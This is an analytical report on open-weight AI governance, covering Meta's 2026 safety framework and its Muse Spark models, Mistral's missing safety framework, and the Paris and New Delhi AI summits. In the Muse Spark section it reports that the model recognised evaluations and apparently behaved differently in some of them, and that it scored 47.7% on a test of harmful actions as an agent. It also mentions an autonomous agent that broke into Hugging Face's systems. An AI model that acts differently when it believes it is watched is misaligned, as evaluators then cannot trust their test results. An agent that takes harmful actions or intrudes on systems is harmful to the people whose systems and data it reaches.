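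Meta's new framework covers more models than the old one. It applies to any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and to any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers models that only match an earlier model Meta judged dangerous without safeguards. The new framework adds loss of control as a risk area.

Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards would apply to open and closed models. In the framework, Meta still argues that publishing weights makes AI more transparent, but it dropped the sentence saying it intended to keep releasing models openly.

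### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta first used the new framework on Muse Spark, a closed model that runs its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower and released the model.

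Meta reports that the deployed system, including its safeguards, scored 98% on BioTIER, the main safeguard test, where 80% was required. But the safeguards also included detecting persistent misuse and tracking suspicious users' activity over time, which Meta can do only on its own computers. Meta did not test the effects of malicious retraining, because users would not have the weights. That was reasonable for a closed release, but the report is therefore not enough to justify publishing the same model's weights.

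Meta also tested Muse Spark against three open models that it did not name. The tests covered tasks that usually hold attackers back:

| Task area | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did at least as well as Muse Spark in two of the three areas. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little biological danger because people could already download a similar model. Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk under the 2026 framework. The results show that the hypothetical case of a model with an open rival of similar ability is realistic. They do not show how Meta would have decided under the 2025 framework, because they come from tests of the models, not uplift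 studies with people.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose one of its example limits for loss of control before it knew Muse Spark's score. The limit is a score of at most 50% on a test of harmful actions by a model working as an agent, and Meta published it only three weeks before the date of the report. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The limit applies only to models that have reached certain abilities, and Meta judged the overall risk to be moderate or lower.

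Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

The next version came closer to the limits. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that the company could not rule out high risk before safeguards in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity. Meta again relied on several layers of safeguards to reduce the risk.

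Meta returned to open release in August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, publishing its 30 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). On 15 October it published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights. This is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run on two powerful desktop computers, where no hosting company would see how people use it.

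Meta reported that it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the thresholds for release. The company now called its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the model card (the technical summary that comes with the weights) and promised a full evaluation report soon.

If the April rules still applied, Meta could have justified this release by finding either that version 1.2 was only a moderate risk even without safeguards, or that its safeguards would withstand determined retraining. The first finding would be somewhat surprising, given the July findings on version 1.1. The second would be a notable technical achievement, because users can usually remove extra safety training by retraining the model. The best evidence would be the model's scores after Meta's own testers had tried to make it dangerous.

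Meta did not commit to publishing the weights of every model version. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model in September.

### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral's record is much shorter than Meta's. METR, an American non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named Mistral among six signatories that had not published a framework. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one, and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower.

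Some secondary tables list Mistral as having a framework. METR's list is better evidence because it gives the title of each company's document, and it included none for Mistral. It is unclear whether Mistral published a framework in 2026.

Mistral does not appear to have explained the omission publicly. The closest thing to an explanation concerns a product rather than the Seoul commitments. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, an analysis of the company's terms, Mistral holds that organisations using this open-weight model in their own products are mainly responsible for suitable safety measures. Mensch had taken the same view before Bletchley. But the framework was supposed to explain which risks Mistral considers too high for it to publish a model, and customers cannot decide that for the company.

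Mistral could more plausibly argue that it didn't need a framework because the commitments apply only to frontier models and none of its models qualifies. But Cohere and the South Korean company Naver both published frameworks, and neither is usually counted among the leading developers. Mistral could also have published a short document explaining why its models fell below the frontier and what it would do if one reached it.

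Publishing model weights does not by itself explain why some companies lack a framework. Of the six without one, all but Inflection have published weights. But Meta and Nvidia also publish weights, and both had frameworks on METR's list.

### What the outside scores measure

Two assessments compare these records with those of closed developers. Stelling and colleagues, from the French non-profit SaferAI, published one in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. In the first version, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Mistral had no published framework to assess, so it received no score.

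Those criteria may suit closed developers slightly better, since an open-weight developer cannot recall a model the way an airline can ground a faulty aircraft. The effect cannot be very large, though, because even the best company earned only about a third of the marks. The study assesses companies' written frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index of companies' safety practices ranks Mistral last. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, a campaigning organisation, argued against LeCun before Bletchley, so openness advocates have some reason to examine its choice of criteria closely. Any index that rewards a company for monitoring its users or withdrawing a faulty model will favour closed developers. But open developers can publish a safety framework, as closed ones can, and Mistral had promised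 to do so.

### The European code

The two companies' positions were reversed in the European Union. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to the *Mistral AI* entry in Europe Alternatives, a directory of European products. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, the law the code was meant to help companies follow.

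Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses must still comply and has to show this in some other way. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. As Constantin points out, the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights of such a model therefore does not release its developer from the safety duties.

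The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with open weights more directly than the Seoul text does. It requires companies to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them. It also requires safeguards that are robust enough for the planned release method against attacks, including fine-tuning. An open-weight developer has to meet this second requirement before anyone downloads the model.

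The Code of Practice also requires a signatory with a systemic-risk model to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. The company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that European officials have read but that is not public. That might satisfy the code, but Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one.

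## How open source gained ground at the Paris summit

The safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. The French organisers made the summit far larger than Bletchley, with almost 1,000 people attending on the first day. In their declaration, the participants named open AI models as a focus of their work, whereas the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier had not mentioned them.

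### The French organisers

President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, who had signed Mozilla's statement on openness in 2023, as his special envoy for the summit. Jean-Noël Barrot, who was foreign minister by the time of the summit, and Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman and a member of the summit's steering committee, had also signed it. The openness advocates had been guests at Bletchley and disliked its agenda, but people who had signed their main text helped prepare the agenda for Paris.

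The signatures alone do not show much. The statement was vague, more than 1,800 people signed it, and Bouverot had other qualifications, including co-chairing France's national commission on AI. The steering committee was also large. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, it included representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions, along with academics, companies and campaigners.

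The press kit helps explain why the organisers liked open source. Macron wrote in it that the future of AI was a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence". The organisers complained of "excessive concentration" in a market that a few private companies controlled. They also boasted of France's "unique open source ecosystem", citing Mistral, Hugging Face and scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. The French government wanted to depend less on American companies, and France's best-known AI companies worked with open models, so it had good reason to favour openness whether or not anyone lobbied it.

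The organisers divided the preparation into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 700 people worked on them from the summer of 2024. Severe risks came under trust in AI, which also covered disinformation and discrimination. Open source came mainly under public interest AI, whose envoy, Martin Tisné, wanted a global platform to develop shared data and open models that any country could reuse. But the plan allowed for "open access or controlled access depending on resources".

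Openness was also part of the trust track. The organisers credited Bletchley with starting work on a scientific consensus about AI risks, and thought it was time to develop "open, universally accessible technical solutions", by which they meant tools that make AI safer. Someone can want those tools to be free for everyone and still think that publishing the weights of a very capable model is dangerous.

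The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three main objectives for the meeting: wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. These objectives do not include preventing misuse or loss of control, the two worries that had shaped the Bletchley programme.

### The Columbia Convening

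Mozilla had by then begun to work with the French organisers. On 19 November 2024, it held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. It chose the eve of a meeting of governments' AI safety institutes. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) describes the convening as an official event on the road to Paris. Around 100 events had that label, so it meant fairly little, but the French government also co-sponsored the convening, and its minister for AI gave the closing remarks.

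More than 45 people took part. They included staff from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but also from Google DeepMind and the US AI Safety Institute. Twelve of them had spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. The result was "A Research Agenda for a Different AI Safety", which had five parts:

- **Definitions of harm.** Participants doubted that any model could be safe for every purpose. They thought companies defined harm too narrowly, and wanted separate frameworks for particular uses, with clearer ways for injured people to seek redress.
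- **Safety tools for open models.** Developers struggled to find good tools and to afford them. Participants proposed standard tests that someone would keep up to date, and open datasets to run them on.
- **Content classifiers.** These are programs that sort text or images into acceptable and harmful. Developers had no common way to compare them, and many of the existing ones suited Western countries better than others.
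- **Agents.** An AI agent takes actions, such as booking travel or changing software. Each action may look harmless while the combination does damage, so filtering the system's text is not enough.
- **Public participation.** Participants looked for ways to let the communities that AI affects contribute data and judgements, with their consent and some reward.

The section on agents anticipated a problem that Hugging Face faced in July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into its systems. The agenda is also evidence against the common complaint that openness advocates are not interested in safety.

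But the published summary does not address the main objection to open weights. It does not include any guidance on what a developer should do if it finds a dangerous ability in a model it plans to publish. Most of the tools would help a developer that wants to protect its users, but someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model can run it without the tools. The participants had widened the meaning of safety to include harms that open tools clearly help to reduce, and spent less time on the harms that make releasing weights hardest to justify.

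In December, Mozilla helped run a second official event, at the École normale supérieure in Paris. According to Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025), participants worried that policymakers saw "open source" as an ideological position. Some suggested talking about public interest AI instead, because the summit already had a track on it and the idea was easier to connect with society's goals. They wanted governments to see openness as a main route to AI that serves the public.

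The summit's group on public interest AI had been meeting since June 2024, six months before the workshop. This timing is some of the best evidence about who influenced whom. On public interest AI, the advocates were fitting their case to an agenda the hosts had already chosen, though they may have helped to make openness a larger part of it.

Participants at the workshop also argued that the leak of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 had shown many fears about openness to be unfounded. People did obtain a model of that strength without a disaster, but this did not establish what would happen with the much stronger models that governments had worried about at Bletchley.

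### DeepSeek's release

On 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. The weights were released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly a fifth of its stock market value in a day. According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2025), R1 had apparently reduced the cost of training a large language model from $100 million to $5 million. Such comparisons depend heavily on what a company includes in the cost of training, but investors evidently took the threat to expensive closed models seriously.

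DeepSeek also published a detailed account of its methods, but not its training code or data. Hugging Face began work almost immediately on a fully open version, which openness advocates saw as an excellent example of how people could build on a published model. OpenUK recounts that ten days after the release, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

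R1 made it harder to argue that American and European companies could keep advanced abilities out of circulation by withholding their own weights. But publishing those abilities was no safer than before, and someone worried about proliferation could conclude from R1 that the problem had become more urgent.

The release was also awkward for Mistral, which had presented itself as the open alternative to American companies and now had a cheaper Chinese competitor. French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* described growing doubts about whether Mistral could compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek.

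OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, found that DeepSeek was less central to the conversation in Paris than people had expected, and thought that too few people there understood open source well enough to explain its significance. In a later discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI*, Bouverot observed that open-source tools had helped China catch up and that European countries saw open source as a way to compete.

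### Openness advocates in Paris

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, used the summit largely to promote his company. "Our goal is to be a global market leader," he told the French Tech Journal, as Mistral announced a series of business deals. A few days earlier, Mistral had launched an app for its assistant, Le Chat, and Mensch had told Reuters that "the French and the whole world are realising that European players count", as Loeve reported. In 2023 he had argued about who should be responsible for making models safe, but with a sympathetic host he could instead talk about Mistral as a European supplier.

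Mensch also backed Current AI, a new foundation for public interest AI. Free Malaysia Today's *11 tech bosses back launch of ‘public interest’ AI partnership* (2025) lists him among the supporters, along with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, signed an open letter on the same theme, which called for public datasets and incentives to develop "small" AI models (Kahn, 2025, *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*). Small models are cheaper to run and usually less capable, so people who worried about frontier models had little reason to object to the proposal.

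Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, supported the launch of ROOST, a non-profit that makes open-source tools for online safety. The slogan at the launch was "tools not rules". Brock attended too, and welcomed what she called a shift "from safety to solutions".

Other speakers also made the case for open source. At the opening, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University warned that innovation would suffer if algorithms, data and computing power belonged to a "handful of companies", and urged people to work with the open-source community. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, described collaborative, open-source solutions as part of Europe's approach. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source AI systems that would increase trust and reduce bias. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action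 Summit*, Baker singled out the last two speeches as especially notable.

Brock contrasted this with a story that people said the words "open source" only twice at Bletchley, once for China and once for France. The story cannot be literally true, since participants discussed open source in the Bletchley roundtables, but the tone in Paris was different, with heads of government recommending open source from the stage.

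### The declaration

Open source made its clearest gain in the first paragraph of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The participants based their work on science, solutions and policy standards, and described the solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The priorities they listed later include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and avoiding market concentration.

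No earlier summit declaration had recommended open models in this way, but the commitment is slight. The participants did not promise to publish anything. They also did not define an open model or use the term "open source", so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence could qualify.

The clumsy but important phrase about "countries frameworks" seems to mean that governments would support open models as far as their own laws allow. A country that required strict tests before release could have endorsed the sentence, and so could China. The phrase also left room for the safety duties in the European Union's AI Act.

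The declaration refers to safety several times. The participants commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but they did not mention weapons, misuse by hostile groups or loss of control. In the paragraph on trust and safety, the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on "information integrity", roughly whether people can rely on what they read and see.

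A copy of the AI Action Summit statement on the Canadian government's website lists 58 countries as signatories, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's list also includes international organisations, research institutes and associations, but only one company, Hugging Face. It includes INRIA and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, and the heads of both had signed Mozilla's statement in 2023. Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, OpenUK, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. It is unclear how many of them the organisers asked, so their absence is weak evidence of their views.

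Governments had settled the wording before anyone spoke in Paris, so the speeches cannot explain it. All the EU's member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The text that officials circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), already contains the phrase about open models, word for word. Negotiators later changed a sentence about international governance, but not the passages on openness.

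### Current AI and ROOST

The organisers wanted the summit to produce more than a text, and two of the projects launched there involved openness. The larger was Current AI, which Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, described as a foundation for "public goods" in AI, funded by the French government, companies and charities. It had $400 million committed at launch and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

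The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* sets out three areas for funding: data, including local datasets for health, education and the media; openness, which covers "open standards and tools"; and accountability, such as audits and public oversight. Tisné said data would be a particular focus.

Current AI's plan therefore had little to do with the dispute about publishing the weights of frontier models. A medical dataset in a language that big companies neglect is useful to a hospital whether the model trained on it is open or closed. This helps explain how Google and Salesforce, which sell closed products, could support the same foundation as Hugging Face and Mensch. It also means the foundation's size is a poor measure of support for open weights. Even Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst who disliked most of the summit, thought Current AI was clearly good.

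ROOST was much smaller. OpenUK put its initial funding at about $30 million. Its founders argued that no company should gain a competitive advantage from online safety, so developers should build the basic tools together and let everyone use them. The Columbia Convening had identified much the same need. Participants at the December workshop had also heard that researchers and start-ups struggled to get the data to recognise known images of child sexual abuse.

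The case for open tools of this kind is strong, because a small website cannot afford to build its own system for finding abusive images, and outsiders can inspect an open one for mistakes. Open-source safety tools also had support in more than one camp. Britain's AI Safety Institute had reached a similar conclusion about its own work, and in May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing language models, under the MIT licence.

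"Tools not rules" is a weaker argument because a tool works only if developers choose to use it. A government that wants every company to screen for a particular harm may need a rule as well as a tool.

### Safety work on the margins

The change of agenda hurt the International AI Safety Report most. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, and about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio completed the 298-page first full edition just before the Paris summit. The declaration does not mention it, and Wildeford complains in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the organisers relegated it to one of many side events and then ignored it.

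Some openness advocates did not mind the report's lack of prominence at the summit. Brock thought it was out of step with the summit's practical approach. She enjoyed a joke by Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, who told Bengio at an event before the summit that the report was "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read). Yet OpenUK acknowledged that the experts had examined open weights at length and recognised the importance of open source. The organisers could have given the report a prominent place without turning the summit against open models.

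The main programme also dropped the follow-up to the Seoul commitments. The press kit had promised "an opportunity to take stock" of these safety commitments by leading companies, which had been working towards the summit as a deadline. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported the omission in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

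This was convenient for Mistral. A session on the frameworks would have drawn attention, in front of the French president, to the fact that the most prominent French developer didn't have one. Wildeford noticed the gap at the time but was more worried that "no one cares". The organisers may have wanted to spare Mistral, but there is no direct evidence that they did, or that Mistral asked them to. They could also have dropped the session because they had five tracks to fit into two days and were not very interested in frontier risks.

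The deadline still had some effect. Wildeford praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI for publishing or improving their commitments before the Paris summit. But he thought the summit itself had done nothing to move companies further. Governments had not told companies where their thresholds were too vague or pressed for better tests, and the summit produced no new set of company safety commitments.

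### Critics and defenders

Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing the risks of AI. They objected to banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and to the organisers' habit of treating fears about AI as exaggerated when developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents. But they did not want to abandon what France had started. They proposed, among other things, splitting future summits into two tracks, one on frontier risks and one on the public benefits of AI.

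Dario Amodei of Anthropic thanked the French government in a statement the company published, but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He said three subjects deserved more attention: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and the effect on jobs. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. He did not mention open models, so his criticism is not evidence that he objected to the summit's support for them.

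Wildeford agreed with the British government's reasons for refusing to sign. A spokesperson had said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Wildeford was glad that Britain and the United States had not signed, but he blamed the text for dividing countries that had been united at Bletchley.

Other critics did not want to return to the Bletchley agenda. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, but they too saw a missed opportunity for global governance. Davies (2025) took the headline *'Devoid of any meaning'* from another expert's verdict on the declaration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found few concrete actions behind the objectives and reported that some European officials were considering asking for the summits to end.

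Before the meeting, Bouverot said in an interview quoted in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks", but she wanted equal effort on the benefits. The organisers could fairly say that they had brought many more countries into the discussion, along with subjects that matter to those countries, such as jobs and energy. This does not explain why they left out the stock-take they had promised, which would have taken perhaps an hour.

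Baker's assessment for Mozilla was very different from the critics'. She wrote that people at Bletchley had framed open-source AI as a risk, whereas in Paris they increasingly recognised that openness was essential to safety. She exaggerated the contrast, since participants at Bletchley had recorded benefits as well as risks. Many speeches in Paris did fit her description, but politicians' growing belief in the safety benefits of openness is not evidence that the claim is true. She did not address the complaints about the Safety Report and the Seoul frameworks. As a member of the steering committee, she was also partly judging her own work.

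### What moved the agenda

The order of events rules out some explanations for the change:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Group on public interest AI starts meeting |
| 19 November 2024 | Columbia Convening in San Francisco |
| December 2024 | Openness workshop in Paris |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1; Donald Trump takes office |
| 6 February 2025 | EU member states finish voting on the declaration |
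| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

DeepSeek's release came too late to have shaped the summit's five tracks. It could in principle have affected the declaration, but negotiators would have had little more than two weeks to add a new idea and get dozens of governments to accept it. More likely, it made an existing message more convincing. A French official who called open source a way to catch up with American companies in November 2024 could cite DeepSeek as an example by February 2025.

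The new American administration also took office after France had set the agenda. It cancelled President Biden's order on AI and sent Vice President JD Vance to Paris, where he argued for optimism and against heavy regulation. Vance suggested that demands for safety rules mainly helped big technology companies, which was close to what LeCun had said before Bletchley. Wildeford disputed this, saying that large companies generally lobby against regulation. Vance's speech made it harder to revive the safety agenda in Paris. But the United States did not sign the declaration, so American pressure probably does not explain the declaration's support for open models.

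French industrial policy best explains most of the change. It was in place early enough to influence the summit, it covered the whole programme, and the organisers stated it openly. They wanted independence from a few foreign companies, and open models offered some. The policy also explains the attention to jobs, energy and culture, which openness advocates had not particularly asked for.

This policy is difficult to separate completely from the campaign for openness, because Mistral and Hugging Face were among both the campaign's advocates and the companies that the French government wanted to promote. When Macron's officials praised open source, they might have been repeating the companies' arguments or pursuing the national interest as they already saw it. Brock credited both the French open-source community and the "progressive policies" of Macron and his advisers.

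Mozilla and its partners produced a research agenda with French sponsorship, gave officials a way to talk about openness as a form of safety, and had a chairwoman on the steering committee. LeCun helped launch ROOST. Without these open-source advocates, France would probably still have held a summit about access and competition, but it might have had less to announce about open tools.

There is much less evidence that open-source advocates pushed severe risks off the programme. The Columbia Convening was a meeting about safety, attended by a member of the US AI Safety Institute, and Mozilla had never asked governments to stop checking on companies' promises. Some advocates, such as Brock, welcomed the change in emphasis. But the French organisers, who had announced a review of the Seoul frameworks only weeks before, made the decision to leave them out.

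## Openness and the narrower company pledges at New Delhi

The Paris summit produced no new company safety commitments. A year later, on 19 February 2026, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary pledges at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies that signed promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models across more languages and cultures. Neither pledge deals with weapons, hacking or loss of control.

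### The two pledges

The first pledge is to publish statistics from anonymised and aggregated usage records. A company removes anything that identifies a person, then combines the records, so a reader might learn what share of requests in India concern accounting but not who made them. The Indian government wants to use these figures to plan for changes in jobs and skills. Companies can publish them directly or through international collaborations, as Kumar reported in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026).

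Under the second pledge, companies will work together on tests for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. This has some bearing on safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language its developer hardly tested. Fortune (2026) described the two pledges as "a pair of safety commitments". That description overstates them, since a company could keep both pledges and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

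According to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, companies have until the next summit, in June 2027, to publish their usage figures. The consultancy expected them to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme for companies to describe how they manage AI. That framework was updated in May 2026, but Brookings, an American think tank, noted that G7 leaders did not mention the process in their later texts.

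The New Delhi pledges are much narrower than the Seoul commitments:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI; how well it works across languages and cultures |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to withhold a model | Yes, in extreme cases | None |
| Reporting | Safety framework, due by the Paris summit | Usage statistics, due by the Geneva summit |

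The Asia Group names 11 signatories to the New Delhi pledges. Seven of them had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the Seoul commitments still apply to their 20 signatories, but considers the future of such standards uncertain as the summits turn to other subjects.

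### Whether Mistral signed

Mistral probably did not sign the New Delhi commitments. It is missing from The Asia Group's list of signatories and from a shorter one in Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. However, The Asia Group's list may be two names short, because Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories.

Vaishnaw called company leaders to the stage by their first names. A machine transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) records 12 names, including Sundar, Sam and Dario, but not Arthur. Arthur Mensch spoke at a summit session with other chief executives that afternoon. A colleague could have gone on stage for him, and one of the names, Andrew, is hard to match to any company on the lists.

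If Mistral declined, its reason is unknown. The language pledge should have suited it well, since its Saba model for the Middle East and South Asia supports Arabic, Tamil and Malayalam. The usage pledge might have been harder for a company that publishes weights.

### Counting use on other people's machines

A company that hosts its model already has the records it needs to keep the usage pledge. It can sort a sample of conversations by subject and publish the totals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already offering something similar at the afternoon session, where, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he promised to share data on AI's economic impact to help shape policy.

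An open-weight developer gets no such records from copies that other people run. It could try to fill the gap in several ways:

- **Its own service.** Many open-weight developers also host their models. Meta has its AI assistant, for example, and Sarvam introduced a multilingual chatbot at the summit.
- **Other hosts.** Cloud companies that run the model for customers could supply totals. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest, signed the commitments.
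- **Downloads.** These are easy to count but say little about use. One copy may serve a whole hospital while another sits unused on a disk.
- **Surveys.** Mittal cites a survey by India's competition authority, which found that 76% of Indian start-ups build their applications on open-source technologies. A survey can reach people the developer cannot see, though this one covered much more than AI models.

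The developer could also add software that reports usage back, but people can run the weights without it, and many choose a local model so that nothing leaves their computers.

Figures from the developer's own service could be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service handles 1 million requests a day, 40% of them about programming, while copies on other people's machines handle another 9 million, 10% of them about programming. The developer would publish a figure of 40%, but the true share across all 10 million requests is 13%. A government that planned training schemes around the published figure would overestimate the demand for AI in programming by a factor of about three.

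The developer would probably still have kept its promise, because the reported terms do not require the statistics to cover every copy of a model. A careful developer would state what share of use its figures might miss, or pool data with hosting companies and researchers, which the option to publish through international collaborations seems to allow.

Open-weight developers have an advantage with the second pledge, because outsiders can test their models in any language without asking permission. Some also had products that suited the pledge. At the summit, Cohere's research arm launched open-weight models covering more than 70 languages, and Sarvam presented a model that supports 22 Indian languages.

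### Open source in the New Delhi Declaration

Governments adopted a separate text, the New Delhi Declaration, on 21 February. Its passage on open source comes under economic growth and social good. According to the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate," can help people expand and reproduce AI systems and adapt them to different sectors.

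The text favours open source, but within careful limits. The governments wrote of applications rather than models, and an application with published code can still depend entirely on a closed model. "Other accessible AI approaches" could include a cheap hosted service. "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when openness is a good idea, so a government could restrict the release of very capable weights without contradicting the text.

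At Paris, governments referred directly to "open AI models". The New Delhi text uses the term "open source", which advocates had wanted, but it is less clear about weights and does not commit anyone to publishing anything. Governments only "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources and which they describe as voluntary and non-binding.

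Mittal, writing for Carnegie India, similarly finds that the declaration treats openness as appropriate only where the context warrants it. She also considers the declaration a step beyond Paris, partly because the United States and Britain signed this time. The Week (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the text when governments adopted it, and others joined later. China also signed, although according to OpenUK it had no representatives at the summit.

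Mittal attributes the wide support to the many uses of openness. Poorer countries could see it as a way to spread the benefits of AI, middle powers as a way to catch up with the United States and China, and others as a basis for common technical standards. This explanation is plausible, but the signatures are weak evidence for it. The passage on open source committed governments to very little, and Britain's stated objections to the Paris text were not about open models.

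### Sovereignty and the off button

Before the summit, Mozilla (2026) announced it would present open source as "the path to both economic and digital sovereignty". Sovereignty here means a country can keep using and adapting a technology without depending on a foreign supplier. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, described a choice between renting AI from a few global corporations and taking back control.

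Mensch made the same case in his keynote. "Everyone that runs AI workloads should have access to the on and off button," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. He urged governments to invest in AI infrastructure and use local and regional suppliers. European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* quotes him warning against a world in which "three or four enormous companies" own the making and deployment of AI.

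At Bletchley, scientists had asked for off switches that nobody could remove, so that people could stop a dangerous system. Mensch, by contrast, wanted customers to control the off switch so that a supplier could not cut them off. The US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models four months later showed that his worry was reasonable, though the same independence also protects attackers.

Other advocates wanted countries to build models together. Yann LeCun, who had argued for openness at Bletchley and Paris, said in New Delhi that he was trying to bring partners together to build a global language model. Speakers at a session held by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software and data for development, discussed obstacles that published weights alone would not remove, including a shortage of good open data and of people with the skills to use it.

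Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) describes steady progress for open-source AI since Bletchley, where Mozilla thought people had "vilified" it as a security risk. Mozilla saw opinion begin to shift at Paris and found "undeniable recognition" of open source in New Delhi. Like Baker after Paris, it exaggerated how hostile Bletchley had been. OpenUK describes similar progress, although its report gives two versions of which delegations spoke about open source at Bletchley.

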